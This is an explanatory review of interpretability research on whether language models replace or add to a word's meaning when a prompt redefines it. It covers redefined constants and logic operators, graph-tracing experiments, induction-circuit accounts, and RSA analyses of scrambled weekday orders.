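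According to the abstract, performance degrades with scale, but the paper also reports that larger models gave more correct answers after redefinitions. They also gave more anchored answers, and fewer refusals and other errors. This trend is less worrying than a decline in the ability to use new definitions would be.

The first-digit questions are a cleaner test because they name the redefined constant. For swapped constants, Mistral Large anchored on these questions twice as often as Mistral 7B, but the three Llama models showed no steady trend. Some anchoring is therefore real, but the evidence that it grows with size comes largely from the ambiguous questions.

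Asking models to reason step by step did not reliably reduce anchoring, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking mode helped only slightly. Including examples of redefinitions in the prompt worked best for half of the models. These results fit the idea that some prompts were ambiguous. Examples show how the questioner wants the redefinition applied, while longer reasoning may lead the model back to the ordinary reading.

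### Tests from 2026

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 short problems in logic and circuit design (*When Models Ignore Definitions*). They use "semantic override" to mean that a model reverts to a symbol's usual meaning despite a new definition. Krishna Kumar uses the term for the reverse. Claude and ChatGPT each solved six of the seven problems with redefined operators or gates (85.7 per cent) and Gemini solved five (71.4 per cent), so the result rests on four mistakes in total.

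One problem defines AB as A + B and asks for a simpler form of AB + A′B. In ordinary Boolean algebra, AB means "A and B", the plus sign means "or", and A′ means "not A", so the expression simplifies to B. Under the new definition it becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered B, so they clearly failed to apply the new definition. They could surely have solved the problem if they had used it.

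Claude's mistake is harder to interpret. The prompt said that a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which describes an AND gate. Claude rejected the statement and used the standard definition of NAND. Thota and colleagues counted this as wrong, but the statement could just as easily be read as an error that a helpful assistant should correct. How often a model obeys a redefinition will depend partly on whether the prompt makes clear that the new meaning is intentional.

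Newer models sometimes make a related mistake on much harder questions. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5. The stronger ones usually apply the right physics, but their remaining errors include giving a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question calls for. The questions don't redefine any terms, so this is only indirect evidence about redefinitions.

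### When later usage conflicts with a stated rule

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested how Qwen2.5 14B Instruct responds when a text states a new meaning and then uses words in a way that doesn't fit it. They combined 30 common words into 870 ordered pairs. For each pair, they told the model to interpret one word as if it were the other, then gave it an unfinished sentence. Their running example uses "mouse" and "letter".

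The test used sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray", and paired the natural ending, here "mouse", with another word, here "letter". With no redefinition, the model gave the natural ending an average probability of 18 per cent and the other word about 0 per cent. After an instruction to interpret "letter" as "mouse", the probability of "letter" rose to 59 per cent and that of "mouse" fell to 2 per cent.

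The researchers then inserted one sentence between the instruction and the unfinished sentence. The inserted sentence either used a word normally ("The mouse eats crumbs") or put the other word in its place ("The letter eats crumbs"). Nothing in the prompt linked it to the instruction. Two kinds of sentence and two directions of redefinition gave four combinations.

| Relation | Instruction | Inserted sentence | Effect on the completion |
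|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | "letter" remains the favourite, with little change |
| Contradicting | Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | The favourite changes from "mouse" to "letter" |
| Competing | Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | The favourite changes from "letter" back to "mouse" |
| Compatible | Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | "mouse" becomes less likely but remains the favourite |

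Goworek and Dubossarsky explain the results by what each inserted sentence implies about the words. In the reinforcing case, "letter" appears where we would expect "mouse", which agrees with the instruction. In the contradicting case, the same sentence implies the opposite substitution. The competing sentence shows that "mouse" still names the animal, so there is less reason to call it a "letter". In the compatible case, "mouse" keeps its usual meaning, but the sentence provides no other word for a letter, so the link between "mouse" and letters weakens but does not reverse.

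Models tend to repeat words from earlier in a prompt, and this simpler explanation fits most of the table. In all four cases, the favourite after the inserted sentence is the word that appears in it. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that this tendency, called contextual entrainment, could contribute to their results. Repetition alone can't explain them, because an inserted sentence had little effect without an instruction before it. But the instruction may make both words plausible endings, so that a recent mention of one is enough to make it the favourite.

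Repetition alone doesn't explain why "mouse" became less likely in the compatible case, or why the two reversals differed in size, so the meaning of the inserted sentence may also matter. Testing inserted sentences that support or undermine the instruction without using either word would help separate the two explanations.

The completion test also measures something the instruction didn't require. The instruction concerned how to read "letter", so a model could follow it and still call a mouse a "mouse". One alternative wording told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them, and the inserted sentences had similar effects in a smaller test with 56 pairs. The model seems to have changed its choice of words even when told not to, so the rise to 59 per cent isn't a straightforward measure of obedience.

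These results come from one model released in 2024, which had to answer immediately without reasoning, but they show that a stated rule can be fragile. Goworek and Dubossarsky also cite a 2026 study by Camassa and Shiller in which models followed repeated examples over an instruction that the examples contradicted. Scores on standard ability tests poorly predicted which models would do this.

### Why obedience doesn't reveal the word vector

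As with the phone company called strawberry, a correct answer could result from replacement, addition or later lookup. A model that gives 4 as the first digit of π may have taken the digit directly from "462" in the definition, without changing the vector at the second "π".

Some of these experiments don't test a word whose vector could have changed. In the flipped-label tests, the new review has no label until the model produces one. The model could recognise the review as positive in the usual way and switch to the other label in its last few layers. The test with "mouse" and "letter" has the same problem, because the model fills a gap at the end of a sentence. The redefined word appears in the instruction and sometimes in the inserted sentence, but the completion probabilities don't measure its vector there.

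When a model doesn't follow a redefinition, the result is also hard to interpret. The new meaning may reach the word's vector too late for later positions to use it, as Lepori and colleagues proposed for ambiguous words. The new meaning may also be present when the model answers, but the old one still determines the answer, as Guo and colleagues found with updated values. Or the model may understand the redefinition and reject it, as Claude may have done with the NAND gate.

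Activation patching works by copying vectors, so it can show how a stated rule affects a word's vector only if the question contains the redefined word.

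## Do word vectors move when examples give a word a new role?

A text can give a word a new role through examples alone. Park and colleagues built a task called graph tracing, in which familiar words repeatedly appear next to unrelated ones. Each word appears many times, so researchers can measure its vector directly instead of relying on the model's answers. The vectors move into an arrangement that matches the new roles. This may be because the model infers each word's role, or only because its attention heads copy information from neighbouring words into each vector.

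### A walk among familiar words

Park and colleagues placed 16 common words, including "apple", "bird", "milk" and "opera", at random on a four-by-four grid. Words next to each other in a row or column are neighbours. A random walk starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour, producing a text such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The model receives only this text, not the grid. It has to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the current word counts as correct.

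Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The researchers averaged each word's vectors over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages with principal component analysis. As the walk grew longer, the 16 points at layer 26 formed a slightly distorted grid, with neighbours next to each other. Llama 3.2 1B and two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

In another version, the words formed a ring, and the text consisted of random pairs of neighbours instead of one continuous walk. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as expected of two fruits. By about layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as they were on the ring, and more context made this clearer. Park and colleagues conclude that the model's learned associations shape the early layers and that context overrides them in deeper ones.

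However, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" could be on opposite sides of the two-dimensional plot and still share a fruit component in directions the plot leaves out. A more direct test would apply a fruit probe to the vector for "apple" late in the walk, with the same words in random order as a control.

### Energy and accuracy

To measure how well the vectors fit the layout, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy:

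E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖², summed over all i and j

Here h_i is the average vector for word i at a given layer, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum counts each link twice because it includes every pair in both orders. Low energy means that neighbours have similar vectors. Energy would also be low if all the words had nearly the same vector, so the researchers repeated the measurement after standardising the vectors. The results were noisier but similar.

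They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to all neighbours of the current word. As the walk got longer, the energy fell, reaching its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They take this as a sign that the model learns the layout first and then uses it to make predictions. They also suggest that the model runs something like an energy-minimising process inside the forward pass. But the order of events is weak evidence of cause, since one process could produce both the layout and, a little later, the correct predictions.

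Park and colleagues therefore also intervened on the vectors. They rescaled the first two principal components of the vector for the last word of a walk to match the average for another word. If these components act as coordinates, the model should now predict a neighbour of that other word. On the grid, its top prediction was one of those neighbours 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the intervention. Changing a third component raised the figure to 68 per cent.

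The components clearly affect the output, although the researchers call the causal relationship incomplete. In a late layer, the test also has the same weakness as a late patch at an ambiguous word, because it could alter the prediction directly even if the model never uses the layout as a map.

Park and colleagues considered whether the model could simply be copying neighbours from earlier in the text. They compared its accuracy with that of an ideal copier that succeeds whenever it has seen the current word before. If the text has l tokens drawn at random from n words, the probability of this is

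p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

With 50 words, p reaches 87 per cent after 100 tokens. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then quickly, which also didn't match a version of the copier that needs a pair to appear twice. This rules out perfect copying, but a pair might have to appear many times before an imperfect copier predicts the second word reliably.

### Weekdays in a new order

The grid used words with no obvious connection to one another, whereas the days of the week are a harder test because they already have an order. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that Mistral 7B arranges the vectors for the seven days at the corners of a heptagon in calendar order. "Very early on Monday" shifted the vector a little towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday, so positions between two days seemed to represent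 times of day.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the circle is really seven separate states. In Llama 3.1 8B, phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the vectors by similar amounts. Moving a weekday's vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how ordinary text affects the arrangement. They took 16-token excerpts from the web that ended in a day of the week and made six more versions of each by swapping in the other days. Vectors for the same day varied widely across excerpts, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. When they subtracted the average of each excerpt's seven versions, the spread fell to 0.23. So ordinary context mostly moves all seven days together and leaves their relations intact. If a word's meaning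 is its role among other words, the vector for "Monday" can move a long way without the word's meaning changing much.

Graph tracing is different because it gives the days of the week new neighbours. Park and colleagues placed the seven days on a ring in shuffled order and gave the model random pairs of neighbours from it. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary weekly circle. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth components, where the energy for the new layout also fell.

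The model's predictions changed more than the plot would suggest. At first they followed the calendar, but this tendency dropped off quickly, and with enough pairs the model came to follow the new order. Someone who looked only at the output might conclude that the new order had replaced the old one. In the vectors, it looks like addition, with both arrangements present at once and the old one still the larger. (*Context Is King* (2026) reports that an arrangement set by a stated rule can dominate a learned one in larger models.)

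The weekday result also suggests that the model could be doing the same thing in both experiments, even though it looks like replacement in the grid experiment and addition in the weekday one. Unrelated words differ from one another in many directions, so a new pattern can take up the first two components without removing any of those differences. Weekdays already differ strongly along two directions, so a new pattern of the same size would fall in later components.

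### Induction circuits

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation of the grid experiment. An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads that together find the last time a word appeared and repeat what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) suggested that these circuits are responsible for much of what models learn from a prompt.

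Suppose a walk contains "apple bird" and later returns to "apple". The circuit works in two steps:

1. At "bird", a *previous-token head* attends to the token just before it and copies information about "apple" into the vector at "bird".
2. At the second "apple", an *induction head* looks for positions that contain this information. It finds "bird", attends to it and raises the score of "bird" as the next word.

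A model can predict the word after "apple" by repeating the word that followed it last time. In a random walk on the grid, that word is always a neighbour of "apple", so the prediction is always valid. After enough steps, the context contains "apple" followed by each of its neighbours, and the model can spread its prediction among them. Neither method requires a representation of the grid as a whole.

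To test this, Arditi scored all 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B by how strongly they showed each of the two attention patterns on repeated random tokens. Arditi then zeroed the outputs of the top-scoring heads during the grid task. The table gives approximate accuracy at the end of a 1,400-token walk. Guessing among the 16 words would score about 19 per cent.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
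|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | Clear |
| 32 random heads | 85% | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | 60% | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% | Still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 60% | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% | Disrupted |

Without the top 32 induction heads, the grid was still visible but the model got much worse at the task, so the layout alone isn't enough for accurate predictions. Accuracy still rose with more context, whereas it stopped improving without the previous-token heads.

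Arditi writes in the post's abstract that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance. That claim is too strong for these results, because an accuracy of 40 per cent is still twice the level of guessing. The remaining ability could come from weaker induction heads that Arditi didn't remove, or from something else. Removing 32 specialised heads may also harm the model in ways that removing random heads doesn't.

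### How copying neighbours produces a map

Arditi also explains the layout itself. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's vector, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. If we average over many occurrences of "apple", the result contains "apple" plus a mixture of its neighbours. Arditi models this as

new e_i = e_i + (average of e_j over the neighbours j of word i)

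A ring of four words shows why this creates a layout. The words are apple, bird, milk and sand, in that order, with sand next to apple. Each word's vector starts with a 1 in its own entry and 0s elsewhere, then receives half of each of its two neighbours' vectors.

| Word | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, ½, 0, ½) |
| bird | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, 1, ½, 0) |
| milk | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, ½, 1, ½) |
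| sand | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (½, 0, ½, 1) |

Before mixing, the squared distance between any two words is 2, so the vectors contain no trace of the ring. After mixing, "apple" and "bird" differ by ½ in all four entries, which gives a squared distance of 4 × ¼ = 1. "Apple" and "milk" still differ by 1 in two entries, so their squared distance stays at 2. The ring has four links, so its energy, counting each link once, falls from 8 to 4. (Park and colleagues' formula would give 16 and 8.)

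A plot of the mixed vectors is a perfect square, with "apple" directly opposite "milk". The two words are no farther apart than before, and look more opposed only because their neighbours have moved closer to both. The same could be true of "apple" and "orange" at layer 26.

Mixing also leaves the 1 in each word's own entry unchanged, so if that entry stands for the word's pretrained meaning, that meaning is fully preserved. Addition alone can therefore produce a layout like the one Park and colleagues found, and the layout by itself isn't evidence that context replaced the pretrained meaning.

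Old differences can still shrink as a side effect, even if no component specifically removes them. Suppose a new order links each day of the week to the days two places away, so that Monday's neighbours are Wednesday and Saturday. On the weekly circle, the average of those two days lies opposite Monday, at 0.22 of the radius from the centre. Adding the average of each day's new neighbours to that day's vector shrinks the weekly circle by 22 per cent, while differences that follow the new order grow by 62 per cent.

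Arditi tried the mixing rule on 16 random vectors with 4,096 entries each. A plot of the vectors showed no structure at first, but a clear grid after one round of mixing. Vectors from Llama fit the explanation too. When "math" followed "plane" or "egg", its vector tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the preceding word.

This challenges the idea that each word's vector encodes its place on the grid. A previous-token head copies only from the word just before, so a single "apple" vector may not contain all of apple's neighbours. The full set may appear only when a researcher averages the vectors from many occurrences.

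The mixing rule is a large simplification, as Arditi acknowledges. If a head added the previous word's vector unchanged, "apple" after "bird" would have the same vector as "bird" after "apple". Real heads multiply the vector by their own matrices before adding it, which lets later layers distinguish the current word from the previous one. The real model also has many heads and feed-forward blocks that transform the vectors repeatedly.

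### Why the layout appears late

Previous-token heads work from the start of a text, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Arditi lists this delay as an open problem. A growing amount of data in the averages can't explain it, because Park and colleagues averaged over only the last 50 tokens of each walk in a batch, with one walk starting from each word. The averages therefore stopped gaining occurrences once the walks were 50 tokens long.

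Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a theory that may fill this gap. In their model, attention heads average over all earlier occurrences of a word, or of its neighbours, rather than attending only to the previous token. As the walk continues, there are more occurrences to average over, so the averages become more stable and the vectors for different occurrences of "apple" draw closer together. Yang and colleagues prove that the distance between the vector for an occurrence at position k and a common vector is at most a constant divided by √k, so the bound at token 1,600 is a quarter of the bound at token 100.

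In their theory, each further layer averages over neighbours again, which favours patterns that change gradually around the layout. With Arditi's mixing rule on a ring of ten words, one round of averaging multiplies a pattern that makes a single wave around the ring by 1.81 and a pattern with two waves by 1.31. It eliminates a pattern that alternates from each word to the next. After five rounds, the single wave has grown five times as much as the double wave, so the ring would increasingly dominate plots of the vectors.

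This also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero. The jagged patterns, in which neighbours differ most, fade, while the smooth ones persist or grow. Yang and colleagues checked this in Llama 3.1 8B and found that total energy fell across the layers while energy in the smoothest patterns increased.

This process was incomplete after 1,400 tokens in Arditi's plots, where occurrences of a word still formed separate clusters according to the word before them. Arditi's ablations are also in some tension with the theory. Induction heads attend to neighbours as it describes, but the grid survived when Arditi removed the 32 strongest. Weaker heads may be enough to do the averaging. It isn't yet clear which heads make the layout appear late.

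Yang and colleagues go further and argue that repeated averaging "effectively" erases a word's original meaning. A word's pretrained features mostly don't vary smoothly around a random layout, so averaging suppresses them. (If all the fruits happened to be next to each other, "is a fruit" would vary more smoothly and would fade less.) This is the clearest argument that graph tracing could lead to replacement, but it depends on several simplifications:

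- The theory takes the attention patterns as given instead of deriving them from the vectors. The patterns it assumes account for just over 70 per cent of attention in the real model.
- The main version leaves out the residual connections, which carry each word's original embedding forward. Yang and colleagues say that the analysis can be extended to include them.
- The main theorem describes what happens as the text and then the number of layers grow without limit. It shows that the jagged patterns become negligible relative to the smooth ones.

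The weekday experiment suggests that a real model can stop well short of this limit. Even with many pairs in the new order, the old weekly circle was still the largest pattern in the vectors after 21 layers.

The theory also predicts that models will tolerate mistakes in the walk. When Yang and colleagues made 1 per cent of the steps jump to a random word, Llama eventually stopped predicting steps between words that weren't neighbours. Induction circuits could also explain this, because each wrong pair occurs far less often than the correct ones.

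### Does the layout help the model predict?

Arditi calls the layout a by-product of how the model solves the task. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested this by removing the layout from the vectors. After reproducing the grid in Llama 3.1 8B and finding matching layouts for several other graphs, Ransome removed three directions that captured most of the grid plot across ten walks. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing three random directions had no effect.

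Without the main copying heads (the top 32 previous-token heads), accuracy was 28 per cent. Removing the layout's three directions as well reduced it to 20 per cent, close to guessing. Ransome concludes that the layout is a significant part of how these heads help the model, though not all of it.

The experiment shows that the model uses something in those three directions, but it may not be the layout. Those directions best separate the 16 words, so removing them also makes it harder to tell which word is which. An induction circuit needs information about word identity too. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain very little of that information, so they are a weak control. A better control would be to remove three directions that separate the words equally well but don't show the grid.

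Another of Ransome's results supports the neighbour-mixing account. The layout occupied nearly the same directions in every walk when the same words stayed in the same places, but the directions were almost unrelated when Ransome kept the words and shuffled their places. We would expect this if the layout consists of traces of particular neighbours. If the model had a general-purpose map with fixed coordinates, moving the words around shouldn't change its directions.

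In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that models both copy pairs and infer a wider structure. They mixed stretches of walks on a grid and on a ring, both using the same 16 words. With equal amounts of each, both layouts appeared in Llama's vectors, in separate sets of directions. The researchers argue that copying alone would have blended the two, but this doesn't follow. Neighbour mixing adds the vectors of a word's grid neighbours and ring neighbours to its own, and because the two layouts are unrelated, their smooth patterns would mostly lie in different directions. The researchers' energy measure should also have fallen with more context if the ring was forming, but it rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828.

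They then used activation patching, copying the vector at the last word of a grid walk into a ring walk that ended with the same word, and measured how far the predictions moved towards the grid. The shift was 60 per cent at layer 16, 86 per cent at layer 26 and 99 per cent at layer 30. Here too, the vectors copied at late layers may simply have contained the prediction already.

Patches in the last layers also favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring walk. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against pure copying. However, the patched vector came from a grid walk of 1,400 tokens, in which each of the 24 neighbouring pairs would appear about 58 times. The model could have copied those neighbours from the grid walk before the researchers moved the vector. Two mechanisms may operate together, as they conclude, but this test can't rule out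 copying alone.

A better test is whether the model can predict a pair of words that never appears in the prompt. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Gemma 2 27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. Each place on their grid had four related words, such as four animals or four foods, and each time the walk visited a place, it produced one of the four at random. The researchers left some pairs of words from neighbouring places out of the prompt. The model still gave higher scores to these unseen neighbours than to words from places that weren't neighbours, though it did better on pairs it had seen.

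Exact copying of pairs can't explain this result, but a looser kind of copying could, because the four words at each place have similar meanings. If "dog" has often come before "bread", a head that matches similar words might predict "bread" after "cat". The model would then be using the words' pretrained meanings to learn their new roles, rather than replacing those meanings. Hosseini and colleagues did not intervene on the vectors, so they can't say which mechanism is responsible.

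Arditi's account covers only the grid task, where remembering pairs is enough. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, ask whether the same heads can handle patterns with several levels. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, question whether induction circuits are the basis of all in-context learning. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that models often can't apply a layout to other tasks even when one forms, although *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) suggests that worked examples help.

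### Sorting sentences into new groups

Examples can also rearrange vectors in tasks with no chain of neighbours to copy. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters a series of labelled sentences and asked them to label the next one. The two labels had no ordinary meaning. The researchers chose a direction in the model's vector space and labelled each sentence by which side of the midpoint it fell on.

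This let them control how well the new groups matched distinctions the model already made. Some tasks used directions along which the sentence vectors varied a lot, such as the first, second, fourth or eighth principal component. Others used directions along which they varied little, such as the 32nd or 512th. The models learned the first kind of task much faster and more accurately, and improved little on the second kind even after hundreds of examples.

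When a model learned a task well, its final-layer vectors for the two groups became easier to separate. Each group became more compact and spread along fewer directions. Across models and tasks, accuracy correlated with a measure of how easily a straight boundary could separate the groups (0.83) and with the number of directions along which each group spread (−0.87).

These correlations don't show that the rearrangement causes the learning. If the model is about to give two groups different labels, their final-layer vectors will tend to be separated no matter how the model chose the labels. The difference between strong and weak directions is more informative, because the researchers set it before the model saw any examples. It suggests that context regroups things most easily along directions that training has already made prominent. But the new labels apply to whole sentences, and a model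 could learn them without changing what any word in those sentences means.

Xiong and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of six simple learning methods. The models' answers most closely matched those of a method that averages the vectors in each group and assigns a new sentence to the group with the nearer average. Some of the more flexible methods labelled sentences more accurately from the same vectors, so the vectors contained information about the new groups that the models' answers didn't reflect.

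## Does a stated rule displace the old meaning or leave it in place?

When Park and colleagues used examples to give the days of the week a new order, the ordinary weekly circle remained the largest pattern in the days' vectors. A stated rule seems to have a much stronger effect. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin told the model a new order directly, and the old one almost disappeared from their measurements. This is the strongest claim so far that context can overwrite what a model has learned about a word. However, they measured the vector at the end of the prompt rather than at the word itself, and how to interpret the result depends largely on where the vector is measured.

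### A redefined week

Each prompt began by announcing a redefined calendar in which the normal order of the days no longer applied. It then listed the days in a scrambled order. Suppose the list was

Wednesday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Saturday, Thursday

followed by a statement that the list wraps round, so that Wednesday comes after Thursday. The prompt ended with a question such as "What is 1 step after Monday?", to which the answer is now Friday. It gave no examples of the new order in use.

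David and Fomin tested eight models but focused on the two largest, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B. They read the vector three quarters of the way through the layers, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer. For each day, they averaged this vector over 36 questions (six wordings, each with steps of one to six places). They repeated this with ten different scrambles, and did the same for months, clock hours, signs of the zodiac and musical notes.

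### Comparing arrangements

David and Fomin used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, to see which order the seven vectors followed. RSA tests a theory by comparing the distances the theory predicts between items with the distances measured in a brain (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). Here the items are days, and the measured distances come from a language model.

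The calculation starts by subtracting the average of all the vectors, c̄, from each day's vector c_i. The measured distance between two days is then

D_ij = 1 − cos(c_i − c̄, c_j − c̄)

The predicted distance, or template, is the number of steps between the two days on a ring of N items:

T_ij = min(|i − j|, N − |i − j|)

where i and j are the days' places in whichever order the researcher wants to test. Seven days make 21 pairs. The score is the Spearman correlation between the measured and predicted distances, which compares only their ranks. A score of 1 means that both lists put the pairs in the same order of distance, and a score of 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

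For example, suppose a week has four days, ordinarily ordered Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, and the prompt changes the order to Monday, Wednesday, Tuesday, Thursday. Suppose also that the model's vectors for the four days form a square, with the days in the new order around it.

| Pair | Measured distance | Predicted by the new order | Predicted by the old order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Tuesday | 2 | 2 | 1 |
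| Monday, Wednesday | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Monday, Thursday | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday, Wednesday | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wednesday, Thursday | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The score is 1 for the new order and −0.5 for the old one.

The subtraction corrects for anisotropy, the tendency of all of a model's vectors to point in similar directions. Before the subtraction, neighboring days in Gemma 31B had an average cosine of 0.986 in the imposed order and 0.979 in the ordinary week. But the subtraction also removes anything the days share because they are days, so the score measures only how the days relate to one another and can't show whether "Monday" still stands for a day of the week.

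RSA also ignores where in the vector space an arrangement lies. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) used it to compare differences between vectors for states of water, such as the step from icy to boiling, with differences between vectors for temperatures, such as the step from 1 to 100 °C. The two sets of steps had similar patterns (a correlation of 0.62, against an average of about 0.31 when they shuffled the labels). Yet matching steps were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.07, so two arrangements can agree while using different directions. A high score for the redefined week's new order therefore doesn't show whether that order uses the directions that had encoded the old one.

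### The new order at the end of the prompt

The table gives the scores for days and months, averaged over the ten scrambles, when the model had to answer immediately.

| Model | Days, new order | Months, new order | Days, old order | Months, old order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.81 | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemma E4B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
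| Gemma E2B | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 9B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 4B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

In Gemma 31B, the new order scored clearly higher than the ordinary one. Clock hours gave a similar result, with 0.82 for the new order and −0.05 for the ordinary one. Without any redefinition, the ordinary order scored about 0.6 to 0.8 for days, months and hours, so the prompts had a strong existing order to displace.

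Some smaller models did much worse. Qwen 9B kept the ordinary order of days, and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.08 for the new order. David and Fomin conclude that context dominates only in capable models. But on this measure, model family matters at least as much as size. Gemma E2B, the smallest Gemma model, followed the new order of days with no sign of the old one. Qwen 9B, which failed with days, followed the new order of months.

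One possible objection is that the vectors hadn't moved at all and the researchers had merely relabelled a fixed arrangement. To rule this out, they compared two prompts with the same days, one stating the ordinary order and the other a scrambled one. In Gemma 31B, the ordinary prompt gave 0.87 for the ordinary order and −0.10 for the scrambled one. The scrambled prompt gave −0.04 and 0.84. They also scored the vectors from the scrambled prompt against all 5,040 possible orders of seven days, and the imposed order tied for first place. (Fourteen orders must tie, because a ring looks the same from any starting day and in either direction.)

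The new arrangement also appeared when the prompt didn't ask about steps, which suggests that those questions alone didn't produce it. When the prompt only mentioned a day in passing, the new order scored 0.52 higher than the old one in Gemma and 0.41 higher in Qwen 27B. When the prompt put the day in a short story, the gap was 0.46 in Gemma and 0.41 in Qwen.

The old order's score of −0.03 is what we would expect if nothing of the week were left, since a perfect ring in a randomly scrambled order would also score about zero, on average, against the ordinary week. But a small remnant could go undetected. If the vectors contained both rings in separate directions, each ring would contribute to the distances in proportion to the square of its radius. A weekly ring a third as wide as the new one would account for only a tenth of the average distance, and other differences between the vectors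 could easily mask it.

### A ring or a tree

David and Fomin also varied the kind of relation stated in the prompt. One prompt arranged the seven days in a cycle, and another arranged them in a family tree, with one day as the parent of two others and so on. The template for the tree was based on each day's depth, the number of steps from the top. The cycle scored 0.72 against its own template in Gemma 31B and 0.71 in Qwen 27B, and the tree scored 0.67 and 0.68 against its own. David and Fomin argue that a model that only relabelled a stored ring could not produce a tree.

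The argument against a fixed ring works, but the vectors only loosely formed a tree because they mainly encoded depth. In trees that the researchers made from everyday nouns, words at the same depth lay close together, while parents and children, which a tree links directly, were the farthest apart. David and Fomin don't claim that the vectors copied the tree faithfully. The prompt determined whether place in a cycle or depth in a hierarchy separated the vectors, but it isn't clear that the model represented every branch.

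Their comparison with the ordinary week has a separate problem. They show the same days arranged in the ordinary ring, the imposed cycle and the imposed tree, but they measured the ordinary ring at the day word and the other two at the end of the sentence. The difference between the ordinary ring and the other two therefore reflects a change of position as well as a change of rule. The test with 5,040 orders and the two matched prompts doesn't have this problem.

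The everyday nouns, which included "apple", "river" and "chair", formed cycles as well as trees. These words have meanings but no usual place in a cycle or hierarchy, although the researchers call them meaning-free. The experiment shows that a rule can add relations between words that had none, but it didn't test whether "apple" still stood for a fruit.

### What a score of 0.87 requires

Much less than a complete new ring is enough to produce a score this high. Suppose the vector at the end of the question is an equal mix of the day in the question and the day that follows it in the new order, and that the seven days are otherwise unrelated. The vector for a question about Monday then contains Monday and Friday, and the vector for one about Friday contains Friday and Sunday, so the two share Friday. Vectors for days that aren't consecutive in the new order share nothing, so they are all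 equally far apart.

This arrangement has a Spearman correlation of √0.75, or about 0.87, with a ring of seven, which is also Gemma 31B's score. The match is probably a coincidence, because the real vectors are averages over questions about one to six steps, and the rest of their contents is less regular. But the arrangement shows that a model could score very well by retrieving each day's neighbour from the list, without arranging all seven days in a ring that it could move around. The neighbour-mixing account of the grid experiment works the same way.

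The models' answers fit this more modest picture. Both large models named the next day in the new order without error, but they did worse on questions that required two or more steps. Over one to six steps, Gemma 31B was right 57 per cent of the time and Qwen 27B 44 per cent. Under the ordinary order, both were close to perfect at every distance. When David and Fomin told the models to write out each step, accuracy under the new order rose to 100 per cent for Gemma and 99 per cent for Qwen. The new order therefore didn't simply replace the old one, which the models could follow for several steps in a single forward pass.

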